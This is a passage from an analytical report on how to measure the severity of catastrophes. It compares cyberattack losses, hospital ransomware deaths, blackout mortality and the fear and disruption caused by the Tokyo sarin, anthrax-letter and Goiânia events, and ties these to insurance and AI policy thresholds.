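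The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports a loss of $2.2 trillion for the mildest, and PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023) reports $16 trillion for the most extreme. The most extreme version must have less than a tenth of the weight, because the average is so close to the mildest. An extreme cyberattack would cost more than the average pandemic, so which of the two risks ranks higher depends on the versions an analyst compares. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged nobody had ever seen attacks of this kind.

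Output losses also leave out deaths. *Global health 2050* values the lives lost to COVID-19 at about $40 trillion, compared with an early estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output. If deaths increased the total for Lloyd's pandemic by the same proportion, it would be about $53 trillion, which is 15 times the cyberattack's lost output instead of four times. The cyberattack would cause some deaths too, but they would have to be valued at tens of trillions of dollars for its total to match the pandemic's.

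Lloyd's expected cyber insurers to cover a small part of the $3.5 trillion loss. They collected only about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

### What insurers exclude

Insurers prefer losses that happen at random, with a probability they can assess and a limited maximum size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts these criteria from older work on insurance. A deliberately started epidemic fails all three, as does a nuclear attack.

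Ordinary property policies exclude war and nuclear damage, and many exclude biological and chemical contamination. Cyber losses are harder to exclude. The drug company Merck put its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack at $1.4 billion. Its insurers invoked a war exclusion, but New Jersey courts ruled that it didn't apply. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This requirement removes the largest cyberattacks from the insured-loss curve, much as a payment limit removed most of Peril B.

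Standard US commercial policies covered terrorism until September 2001 (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers then withdrew the cover, which according to Trout and colleagues froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In 2002 Congress created a backstop under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any losses, and above a threshold the government pays most of the rest. The Senate passed a seven-year extension in September 2026, but still had to agree with the House of Representatives on key thresholds, according to Rosanes (2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

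The backstop doesn't require insurers to cover nuclear, biological or chemical attacks if their ordinary policies exclude such causes. But state laws prevent them from excluding these attacks from workers' compensation. A nerve-agent attack on an office would therefore produce large insured losses, while one on a crowd of tourists might produce only small ones.

Insurers are relying on exclusions for AI risks and on coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. Econofact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030, but that CBRN attacks and the collapse of critical infrastructure will need other arrangements, such as government backstops or a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes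 catastrophe bonds.

### Asking insurers to price AI scenarios

Insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster without selling cover for it. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the losses from a severe AI scenario every year. The proposal copies the data call, which is part of the terrorism backstop. Each year the Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate the losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier exercise modelled attacks on nuclear power plants and produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

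Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI-assisted attack would do kinds of damage that insurers already estimate. They are responding to the objection that AI catastrophes could be global, could set off one another and may be impossible to foresee. Their argument is persuasive for severity, because the cost of treating an epidemic's victims doesn't depend on whether the attacker used AI. They add that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

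*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, argued that analysts tend to infer future risks only from past ones, and that writing scenarios systematically can correct this. The 2026 essay adds that underwriting would restrain exaggerated fears, since underwriters routinely put money behind their estimates. But no money depends on an answer to a data call, and real events are unlikely to show that an estimate was wrong. Insurers may also come to rely on the same software. Moody's is already developing a tool for the terrorism exercise, and if hundreds of insurers used it, their answers would amount to far fewer than hundreds of independent opinions.

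A data call also estimates only the loss if the scenario happens. This is enough to place the scenario on a severity scale, but calculating an average annual loss or an exceedance curve also requires a frequency. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues urged modelling firms and regulators to begin work on formal AI scenarios with 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses, like those that exist for cyber. They note that American insurers rated nuclear accidents accurately in the 1970s with very little data, and attribute much of this accuracy to plant inspections. Insurers could similarly inspect an AI developer's safeguards, but not the people planning to misuse its models.

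### Harm that insurers don't pay for

Even a perfect forecast of insured losses would leave out much of the harm. It would exclude the deaths of people without life insurance and most of what governments spend on vaccines, soldiers and emergency payments to people who can't work.

Insured losses also misrepresent where the harm falls. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 580,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa and 71,000 in the United States. Americans own far more insurance, so a curve of insured losses could easily show larger losses in the United States. Ranking by insured loss would therefore overstate cyber risk relative to biological risk, much as using local values of a statistical life would.

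Catastrophe models also assume that hazards don't react to defences. A hurricane doesn't change course because a town has built a sea wall, but an attacker may switch from banks to hospitals when banks improve their security. Suppose better security cuts successful attacks on banks from 10 to 5 a year, and the attackers carry out four extra successful attacks on hospitals instead. A model with a fixed frequency for hospitals would give five attacks prevented, when the true number is one.

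## Indirect deaths and cascading damage from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks on hospitals may kill patients, usually by delaying treatment rather than by tampering with medical equipment. There is no standard way to record these deaths, so a cyberattack's estimated death toll depends heavily on which deaths an analyst counts.

### Four ways to count the dead

- Direct deaths are those that the attacked equipment itself causes, as when a hacked infusion pump gives a fatal dose.
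- Indirect deaths happen because people lose something they need, such as a blood test, heating or an ambulance.
- Excess deaths, as before, are those beyond the number expected without the event.
- Formally attributed deaths are those that an investigator, coroner or court has linked to the attack.

Suppose ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays, disables a city's hospitals for three weeks. During that time 430 of their patients die, compared with 400 in a normal three weeks, so there are 30 excess deaths. Delays and mistakes cause 35 indirect deaths, while cancelling risky operations saves five people. There are no direct deaths because no machine kills anyone. Investigators link two deaths to the attack, so two deaths are attributed to it.

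In practice, nobody would know the figure of 35. The excess of 30 wouldn't be convincing, because a death count that averages 400 typically varies by about 20 by chance. The attributed count includes only cases that somebody investigates, and an attack makes investigation harder. The physician Jeff Tully told Michigan Public (2023) that attacks can damage the systems hospitals use to track patients' care.

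### Patients in attacked hospitals

Pooling many attacks makes it easier to separate their effects from chance. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It studied patients already in hospital when an attack began. Later arrivals are harder to study, because ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere, which would change the death rate even if care stayed the same.

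The researchers compared these patients with others who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before the attack. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. At similar hospitals that weren't attacked, the death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still in hospital than among those who had left, before any adjustment for age or illness. The researchers subtracted this gap from the gap at the 148 attacked hospitals and attributed the remainder to the attack.

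| Version of the study | Comparison hospitals | Increase in in-hospital death rate | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier manuscript | Others in the same state | 0.77 points | 21% |
| Earlier manuscript | Hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points | 36% |
| Published | Matched hospitals in the same state | 1.27 points | 34% |
| Published | Hospitals attacked later | 1.40 points | 38% |

The smallest increase, from the manuscript, could plausibly be due to chance. The published results are more certain, but excluding the two largest attacks lowers the estimate from 1.27 points to 1.15 and makes it much less certain. In the manuscript, McGlave and colleagues found larger increases, of 36% to 55%, in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if disruption was killing patients.

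The study estimates that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, or about one a month, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Paubox reported that an earlier version estimated 42 to 67 deaths. The range of 69 to 76 seems to reflect only the choice of comparison hospitals. Both ends imply about 5,400 exposed patients. Applying the margin of error around the 1.27-point increase to that number gives about 22 to 116 deaths.

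Even 76 deaths is about one for every two hospitals attacked. But the estimate leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans and everyone who arrived after the attack began. McGlave and colleagues found a smaller increase in the death rate, of about half a percentage point, among patients admitted during the first week of an attack. They trust this result less because hospitals probably changed which patients they accepted.

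### Neighbouring hospitals

When a hospital under attack turns patients away, they have to go elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments before, during and after a month-long attack on a nearby health system. During the attack, more ambulances arrived at the two departments, patients waited longer and more people left without seeing a doctor.

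Crowding at hospitals near an attacked one doesn't always cause deaths. Neprash and colleagues estimated that in-hospital mortality at unattacked hospitals in the same region rose by 0.13 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Straw and colleagues cite a more alarming result from Pham and colleagues, who studied people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near the attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so a few cases could change the figure substantially. The two findings are compatible, since a delay that makes no difference to most patients can be fatal in a cardiac arrest.

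The distance to the next hospital also matters. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times as far from the nearest unattacked hospital as attacked urban hospitals were. An average based mostly on urban attacks may therefore understate the harm when the only hospital in a county shuts its emergency room.

### Düsseldorf and Synnovis

In September 2020, a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm died after an ambulance crew in Düsseldorf, Germany, had to take her to another city because ransomware had disrupted the university hospital's systems. DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that the state justice ministry had suggested the delay led to her death, and prosecutors began a negligent homicide investigation. Many news outlets called it the first death from a cyberattack.

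But the chief public prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that her medical condition was the sole cause of death and that the delay made no difference, as Pressman (2020) reports in *Fact check*. Straw and colleagues still cited the news reports about Düsseldorf in 2026. Delays of a few minutes can matter for other patients. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a study of heart attacks and cardiac arrests on marathon days, when ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer and more patients died within 30 days. But a higher death rate across a group of patients doesn't show that any particular delay was fatal.

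The second case has stronger evidence. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which ran blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in London. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments and 1,700 procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first such death that health officials had publicly confirmed.

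According to the trust's fuller statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*, the investigation found several contributing factors. The statement doesn't establish whether the patient would have survived with a prompt test result. One death has been attributed to the Synnovis attack, but the number of indirect deaths is unknown.

The count of less serious harm also changed as the NHS reviewed more cases. The table's first two rows come from Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) and Claims Journal, and the third comes from Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*.

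| Date of report | Severe | Moderate | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 | 119 |
| January 2025 | 2 | 11 | 120 | 133 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 14 | 155 | 170 |

An analyst who scored the attack in its first six months would have found no serious harm. Other attacks have left even less evidence. Irish health officials had no figures for patients harmed by the 2021 attack on the country's hospitals. An Alabama hospital settled a lawsuit alleging that a 2019 attack caused a baby's death, so no court ruled on the cause.

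### What blackouts reveal

No cyberattack has cut power to enough people for long enough to cause a measurable rise in deaths, but blackouts with other causes have. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City. Most were from disease rather than accidents, so doctors would have attributed few of them to the blackout on death certificates.

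In February 2021, a winter storm caused power plants and gas supplies to fail across Texas. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two thirds of them to hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The gap between the official count and the estimate was much wider in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. The official toll was initially 64, and researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months.

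Dividing excess deaths by person-days without power gives a rough death rate for each event. In Texas, a University of Houston survey found that 69% of residents lost power, for an average of 42 hours. In Puerto Rico, a Harvard-led survey found an average of 84 days without electricity.

| Event | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 90 | 8 million | 11 |
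| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 35 million | 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 280 million | 11 |

The rates are surprisingly close, given how different the events were. They suggest a simple formula for a future outage:

D = r × p × t

where D is excess deaths, r the deaths per million person-days, p the number of people affected in millions and t the length of the outage in days. The low estimates below use a rate of 5, for mild weather and good preparation. The middle estimates use 11, and the high ones use 28, the top of the range for Texas.

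| Outage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million people for 1 day | 40 | 88 | 224 |
| 20 million people for 3 days | 300 | 660 | 1,680 |
| 100 million people for 7 days | 3,500 | 7,700 | 19,600 |

The last row matches GovAI's example of a catastrophic attack on the US grid. Its middle estimate of deaths is equivalent to about $109 billion at the official US value of a life, not counting economic damage.

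Several features of the past events may not apply to a cyberattack. The Texas storm killed people on icy roads, and Hurricane Maria destroyed homes and blocked the way to hospitals, so not all of those deaths were due to the loss of power. A cyberattack in mild weather would lack those dangers, and it might also leave the equipment intact. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. The formula gives one to three deaths for an outage of that size, too few to detect in mortality statistics.

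Other differences would make a cyberattack worse. An attacker can wait for a heatwave or a cold spell, and can disable the communications and control systems that engineers need for repairs. The formula also counts the last day of an outage as no more dangerous than the first, although hospitals' generators may run out of fuel. Puerto Rico's experience of a long outage is somewhat reassuring, but its residents received fuel and generators from a mainland that still had power.

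### The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown

Economic losses can spread well beyond the victim even when nobody dies. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, halted production at the start of September 2025 after a cyberattack and began a phased restart in October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

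The centre started from Jaguar Land Rover's normal British output of roughly 5,000 cars a week. It put the company's lost profit and continuing fixed costs at about £108 million a week, then added losses at suppliers, dealers and local businesses. It estimated a total of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that this depended on how quickly production recovered. The company reported £196 million of exceptional costs from the attack in the quarter to September, about a tenth of the centre's estimate. The £196 million excludes lost sales and other firms' losses.

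These estimates can easily count the same loss twice. Suppose a £40,000 car contains £25,000 of parts from other firms. Adding the carmaker's lost sale to the suppliers' lost sales gives £65,000, but the economy has lost only one £40,000 car. Some of that loss is temporary, because buyers may wait for the car, and some is offset by competitors who sell them a different one. Measuring lost profits and unavoidable costs, as the centre did for the carmaker, avoids much of the problem.

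The £1.9 billion cost of the carmaker's shutdown is equivalent to about 180 deaths at the official US value of a life. It reaches level 4 for cost on the UK register's bands, with no deaths. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, WannaCry led to almost 20,000 cancelled NHS appointments and cost the NHS £92 million. That is below level 3 for cost. Scoring by cost alone would therefore rate the shutdown about 20 times as severe as a hospital attack that put far more patients at risk.

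### Rules for attributing deaths

Cancelled appointments are a poor measure of harm, because most patients get their treatment later. But some harm from delay takes years to appear. Straw and colleagues describe Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy stopped during the 2021 attack, which may have given their tumours time to regrow. A study that follows patients for 30 days would miss a fatal recurrence two years later. Counting every recurrence would overstate the harm, because many would have happened anyway. A fair estimate would compare these patients with similar patients who were treated on time.

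An attack may also hasten the deaths of people who were already dying. McGlave and colleagues found more deaths in hospital but no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. If the 30-day measure includes people who died in hospital, some of the extra deaths may have been patients who would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice. The study may also have been too small to detect a real increase over 30 days. How much time each patient lost matters if the unit is years of life. If 76 patients each lost ten years, the total is 760 years, worth about $270 million at the $355,000 a year used earlier. If each lost ten days, the total is about two years, worth $740,000. Counting each death at $14.2 million gives $1.1 billion in both cases.

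When a death has several causes, a severity scale only needs the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the attack. It doesn't have to decide who is responsible, as a court does when applying a phrase like "materially contribute". Suppose a cyberattack cuts a hospital's power, its badly maintained generator fails, and ten patients die who would have lived without the attack or with a working generator. An analyst can reasonably count all ten deaths when estimating the severity of the attack, and the same ten when estimating the benefit of maintenance, as long as the two counts aren't added together. By the same comparison, the Düsseldorf death doesn't count, and the Synnovis death counts only if a prompt blood test would have saved the patient.

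Indirect deaths should be counted for epidemics too, and estimates made afterward often include them. The 26 million excess deaths in *Global health 2050* are nearly four times the roughly 7 million COVID-19 deaths that countries have reported to the World Health Organization. The excess includes people who died of other diseases because hospitals were full. *The impact of hospital saturation on non-COVID-19 hospital mortality during the pandemic* studied 2.3 million patients in France with other acute illnesses. Even where COVID-19 patients filled only 5% to 15% of beds, the other patients' odds of dying were about 5% higher. If 50 in 1,000 would normally die, that is about two more deaths per 1,000 patients. This is fewer than the nearly 13 in the American ransomware study, but a pandemic fills hospitals across the world for months.

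Forecasts count indirect deaths less fully for pandemics than for cyberattacks. The 840,000 deaths in the UK's pandemic scenario are all from the disease itself and exclude people who die because a hospital ward is full. Comparing that figure with the excess deaths from a blackout therefore makes a cyberattack look more severe relative to a pandemic than it is.

### How far the correction goes

Attributed deaths greatly understate the severity of ordinary cyberattacks. Health officials have publicly confirmed about one death, whereas the estimate from the Medicare study alone is around 70. A scale that uses only confirmed deaths would wrongly treat ransomware in hospitals as a purely financial crime. Even after a generous correction, though, the death toll is small compared with that of epidemics. If the true American toll were ten times the Medicare estimate, it would be about 120 deaths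 a year, while influenza usually kills more than 10,000 Americans a year.

Scenarios of cascading failure can greatly overestimate deaths. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulses, told a House committee that losing the grid for a year could plausibly kill 90% of Americans. That is about 2,500 deaths per million person-days, more than 100 times the rate in Texas and 200 times the rate in Puerto Rico. The estimate assumes that food, water and medicine run out and that almost no help or repair arrives for a year. To come close to those conditions, a cyberattack would have to lock engineers out for months or destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

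The blackout records support an estimate in between. An attack that left 100 million people without power for a week would probably kill thousands, enough to reach the top level of the UK register and OpenAI's higher severity threshold on deaths alone. At 11 deaths per million person-days, the entire United States would have to go without power for over seven months to match the 840,000 deaths in the UK's pandemic scenario. About three weeks would be enough if people died ten times as fast because no unaffected region could send help, but no blackout on record shows whether the death rate would rise that much.

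## Disruption and fear caused by chemical, biological and radiological attacks

Some attacks kill few people but disrupt thousands of lives, so the death toll alone understates their severity. Fear of a chemical or radiological release can spread much further than the substance. An accident in 1987 released radioactive material in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, and a dirty bomb would probably cause similar kinds of harm.

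### The Tokyo subway, 1995

Members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Police counted 13 deaths and received injury reports from 6,226 people, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020). Hospitals and clinics saw 5,510 patients, according to *The “Worried Well” Response to CBRN Events* (Stone, 2007), a study for the US Air Force. Doctors rated 17 of these patients critical, 37 severe and 984 moderate, which leaves about 4,500 with mild symptoms or none.

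People who seek care although the poison never reached them are often called the "worried well". In *The Sarin Gas Attacks on the Tokyo Subway*, Beaton, Stergachis and colleagues (2005) report more than four of them for each exposed patient. Patients with mild or no symptoms also outnumbered the rest by just over four to one, so this ratio may partly reflect how ill people were rather than whether they had breathed sarin. Stone suspects that some researchers counted everyone doctors sent home as unexposed. One man walked past an affected station, then vomited at work and had trouble seeing. A doctor told him he had a cold, but he still had eye problems more than a decade later. Anxiety can cause almost all the symptoms of sarin poisoning except pinpoint pupils, so nobody can now reliably separate the exposed patients from the unexposed.

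Sugiyama and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 747 survivors, collected between 5 and 14 years after the attack. About 35% scored high enough to suggest post-traumatic stress, and the risk did not decline with time. The respondents were only 12% of all survivors, and people who still felt ill may have been more likely to attend the health checks where a charity collected the answers. Stone cites another study in which fewer than 3% of victims met the full criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. If the first rate held for all survivors, there would be about 2,200 cases, compared with fewer than 190 at the second rate.

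Suppose each case lowered a person's quality of life by 0.1 for ten years. At the $355,000 per healthy year used earlier, 2,200 cases come to about $780 million and 190 cases to $67 million. The 13 deaths come to $185 million. The psychological harm could therefore be about a third or about four times as large as the harm from the deaths, depending on which study is right.

People also avoided the trains. The Moscow Times reported in *Suspect also injured in nerve gas assault* that ridership the next day, a public holiday, was about 30% lower than on a normal holiday, although officials insisted that the subway was safe.

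### The anthrax letters, 2001

Cleaning up after the letters cost about $320 million, according to *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide in the Decontamination*. That is 4.5 times the official US valuation of the five deaths, $71 million. Two large mail centres closed in October 2001. The one in Washington reopened in late 2003 and the one in Hamilton, New Jersey, in 2005. Postal Service head John Potter asked Congress for about $5 billion, including $2 billion for lost revenue. But that was a request rather than a measured cost, and the attacks of 11 September and a recession had also reduced mail volume.

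Stone reports that officials advised more than 20,000 people to accept treatment. About 7,000 of those offered antibiotics were postal employees in New York, according to *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work*. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* reports that 1,870 of the 2,403 employees at the Washington mail centre received them. The centre had processed some 59 million pieces of mail in 11 days, so it was hard to tell who was safe.

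Most people who took antibiotics were therefore following advice, not panicking, and some people given that advice didn't follow it. Williams, Noviello and colleagues (2002), in *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001*, surveyed 100 postal workers. Of these, 94 obtained antibiotics, 68 started taking them and 21 then stopped. Some doubted that they had been near anthrax, and others had side effects. In a national poll that Stone cites, only 2% of respondents had bought antibiotics, though that share of American adults was about 4 million people.

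### Goiânia, 1987

Two men took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine for scrap and released the radioactive caesium inside. Four people died and 28 had radiation burns, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). Officials monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them (about 1 in 450).

Petterson (1988), in *The Reality of Perception*, studied the social effects during two visits to the city. Of the first 60,000 people monitored, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or similar symptoms, but none of the 5,000 were contaminated. Petterson attributes the symptoms to stress or allergy. However, some people in any group of 60,000 are ill, and those who felt ill had good reason to be monitored. Most of the 5,000 said their symptoms had started before the news broke, so either they remembered wrongly or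 many had ordinary illnesses that they later connected with radiation.

The wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half within two weeks, although the main crops grew outside the city and nobody found contamination in them. Officially recorded sales fell by about 30% over two months, a loss of perhaps $20 million, and Petterson thinks the loss in unrecorded sales was several times as large. Hotels in other cities turned away Goiânia's residents, and more than 8,000 people obtained certificates stating that they were not contaminated.

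Some of the lost trade was a transfer from farmers to buyers who paid half price, and Petterson reports that competing states played up the danger to push prices down. The empty hotel rooms and rotting crops were net losses.

The government's reaction added to the disruption. Under political and public pressure, officials initially evacuated houses where radiation was about a tenth of the lowest level at which international guidance recommended action. They also set strict limits for the later clean-up. The IAEA blames these limits for the large volume of radioactive waste, more than 275 lorry loads.

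### Measuring each kind of harm

| Kind of harm | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Hospital records, graded by severity | Mild poisoning resembles anxiety |
| Psychological illness | Clinical interviews with a representative sample | Questionnaires can give rates ten times as high |
| People without exposure who seek care | Extra visits, minus patients with signs of exposure | Often no test can rule out exposure |
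| Contaminated places | Cost of cleaning, plus the value of lost use | Depends on how clean a place has to be |
| Avoidance | Journeys, bookings and sales compared with normal | Competitors may gain what the victims lose |
| Government reaction | Spending and closures beyond what the hazard required | Experts disagree about what was necessary |

The rows overlap, so an analyst could count the same cost twice. For example, Goiânia's strict limits raised the cost of cleaning, and that increase could be counted under both cleaning and government reaction. Costs are also generally easier to measure than suffering, so a scale limited to what is easy to measure would leave out harms such as survivors' nightmares while including losses from empty hotel rooms.

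No fixed ratio of psychological to physical casualties can fit every radiation event. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* puts the ratio at about ten to one for nuclear and radiation events and cites Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island, but the Three Mile Island accident caused no confirmed radiation injuries.

### Why some hazards frighten people more

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary and controllable they were. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that the answers varied mainly along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they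 wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

Sarin, anthrax and caesium are invisible and unfamiliar, and people don't choose to be exposed to them. Hospital ransomware probably causes less fear per death than attacks with these agents, partly because its victims are so hard to identify.

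Slovic did not treat the public's ratings simply as mistakes, because people also care about consent and about who bears a risk, which a death count leaves out. But some fear rests on false beliefs, such as that a passenger from Goiânia could endanger a whole aircraft.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed that society can amplify a risk. News media, officials and campaigners pass on information about an event and change its emphasis, and people's responses then cause further harm, such as lost sales and stigma. Society can also play down a risk. In Goiânia, newspapers compared the accident with Chernobyl, and residents woke to find streets cordoned off without explanation. Petterson says the government discouraged people from coming to be monitored, but Stone thinks its actions drove them to come. The theory describes such cases better than it predicts them. The public largely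 ignored about 750 hoax letters that were in the post at the same time as the real anthrax letters.

### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear can also cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. In 2004 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years and estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the period to a year and estimated about 1,500. In 2009 Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for weather and other influences and estimated up to 2,300.

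Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the explanation the same year. They found that deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, and blamed stress and impaired driving near the attacks rather than a national switch from planes to cars. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that driving had increased most in states with more highways and cars, and that distance from New York made little difference. Longer airport queues may also have discouraged some people from flying.

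The dispute over causes matters for preventing such deaths, but a severity estimate includes them whatever the cause, so their number matters more here. The estimates of 350 to 2,300 deaths would add 12% to 77% to the attacks' direct death toll of 2,977.

*The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* describes a slower version of the same effect. Some people responded to the stress of the accident and evacuation by drinking or smoking more, so some later deaths from cirrhosis, lung cancer and suicide could count as indirect deaths from the accident.

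### Whether fear should count

The best reason to count fear is that it is real suffering. A person who vomits from fear of radiation suffers even if there was no radiation. Beaton and colleagues similarly argue that Tokyo's "worried well" were not well and needed at least a medical evaluation.

The argument that a scale without fear misses what terrorists aim to achieve is weaker, because severity depends on what happened, whatever the attacker wanted. For example, a cult that tries to kill millions and harms nobody has not caused a severe event.

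Critics' concern that counting fear rewards terrorism is a good reason to be careful with public statements, but it doesn't show that planners should ignore fear. If a government announces that an attack that killed 12 people was as bad as one that killed 60 because the public was terrified, the next group learns that it doesn't need to kill many people.

The objection that fear often rests on misperception is harder to answer. If fear raises a hazard's severity score, governments may shift spending from hazards that kill people to hazards that frighten them. Part of the answer is that accurate information may reduce fear much more cheaply than preventing the hazard would, and officials would get no credit for providing it under a scale that ignores fear.

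Suppose a chemical attack kills 12 people and a ransomware attack indirectly causes the same number of deaths. The chemical attack also leaves 500 people with a psychological illness that lowers their quality of life by 0.1 for ten years, and makes 2 million commuters slightly anxious for a month, which lowers their quality of life by 0.01. The ransomware attack leaves 50 people with the same illness and makes 50,000 hospital patients equally anxious for a month. The table leaves out physical injuries and financial losses.

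| What counts | Chemical attack | Ransomware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $170 million | $170 million |
| Deaths and psychological illness | $348 million | $188 million |
| Deaths, psychological illness and mild anxiety | $940 million | $203 million |

The two attacks are equally severe if only deaths are counted, but the chemical attack is nearly twice as severe when illness is included and more than four times as severe when mild anxiety is added. Most of the increase from adding mild anxiety comes from the 0.01 figure for it, which nobody can measure precisely. If the figure were 0.001, the chemical attack's total would be about $407 million. Psychological illness and harmful avoidance belong in the main severity estimate because researchers can check them against records. Mild anxiety is better reported separately, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a guess about millions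 of people.

### What official scales and AI thresholds include

The UK register scores behavioural effects, including public outrage and changes in what people do, as one of its seven dimensions, so a strong public reaction could in principle raise an event's overall level. Dutch analysts had a separate criterion for public fear and anger.

The US Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 used a formula for the number of people in significant distress:

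S = c × (5F + I + D/2)

where F is deaths, I injuries and illnesses, and D people displaced. The factor c ranges from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for unfamiliar ones. With 4 deaths, 28 people with burns, 200 evacuees and c at 1.3, the formula gives about 190 distressed people for Goiânia. Even if fear caused only a tenth of the 5,000 cases of symptoms, that is 500 people. The formula depends mostly on physical casualties, so it works worst for events in which fear spreads far beyond them.

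AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled chemical, biological or cyber terrorist attack as credible, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. But AI policy thresholds based on casualties and financial damage don't measure fear or avoidance separately. The anthrax letters killed or infected 22 people and cost $320 million to clean up, so on these figures they fall short of both thresholds in California's SB 53. The 32 people killed or burned in Goiânia are also too few to meet the casualty threshold. The Tokyo sarin attack narrowly meets it, because 54 people had severe injuries, according to Byers (2014) in *Deliberate chemical attack*. The attack would pass easily if a court counted lasting psychological illness as a serious injury, which the law's threshold doesn't explicitly include or exclude.

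## Cyber capability as a means to other catastrophes

Aum Shinrikyo had to make its own sarin, but a hacker who took control of a chemical plant could release poison that somebody else had made. The break-in itself might cost the plant's owner very little. Enabling harm is the harm a cyberattack causes by making another disaster more likely. An analyst could count the deaths from the release under either cyber or chemical, but counting them under both would be a mistake.

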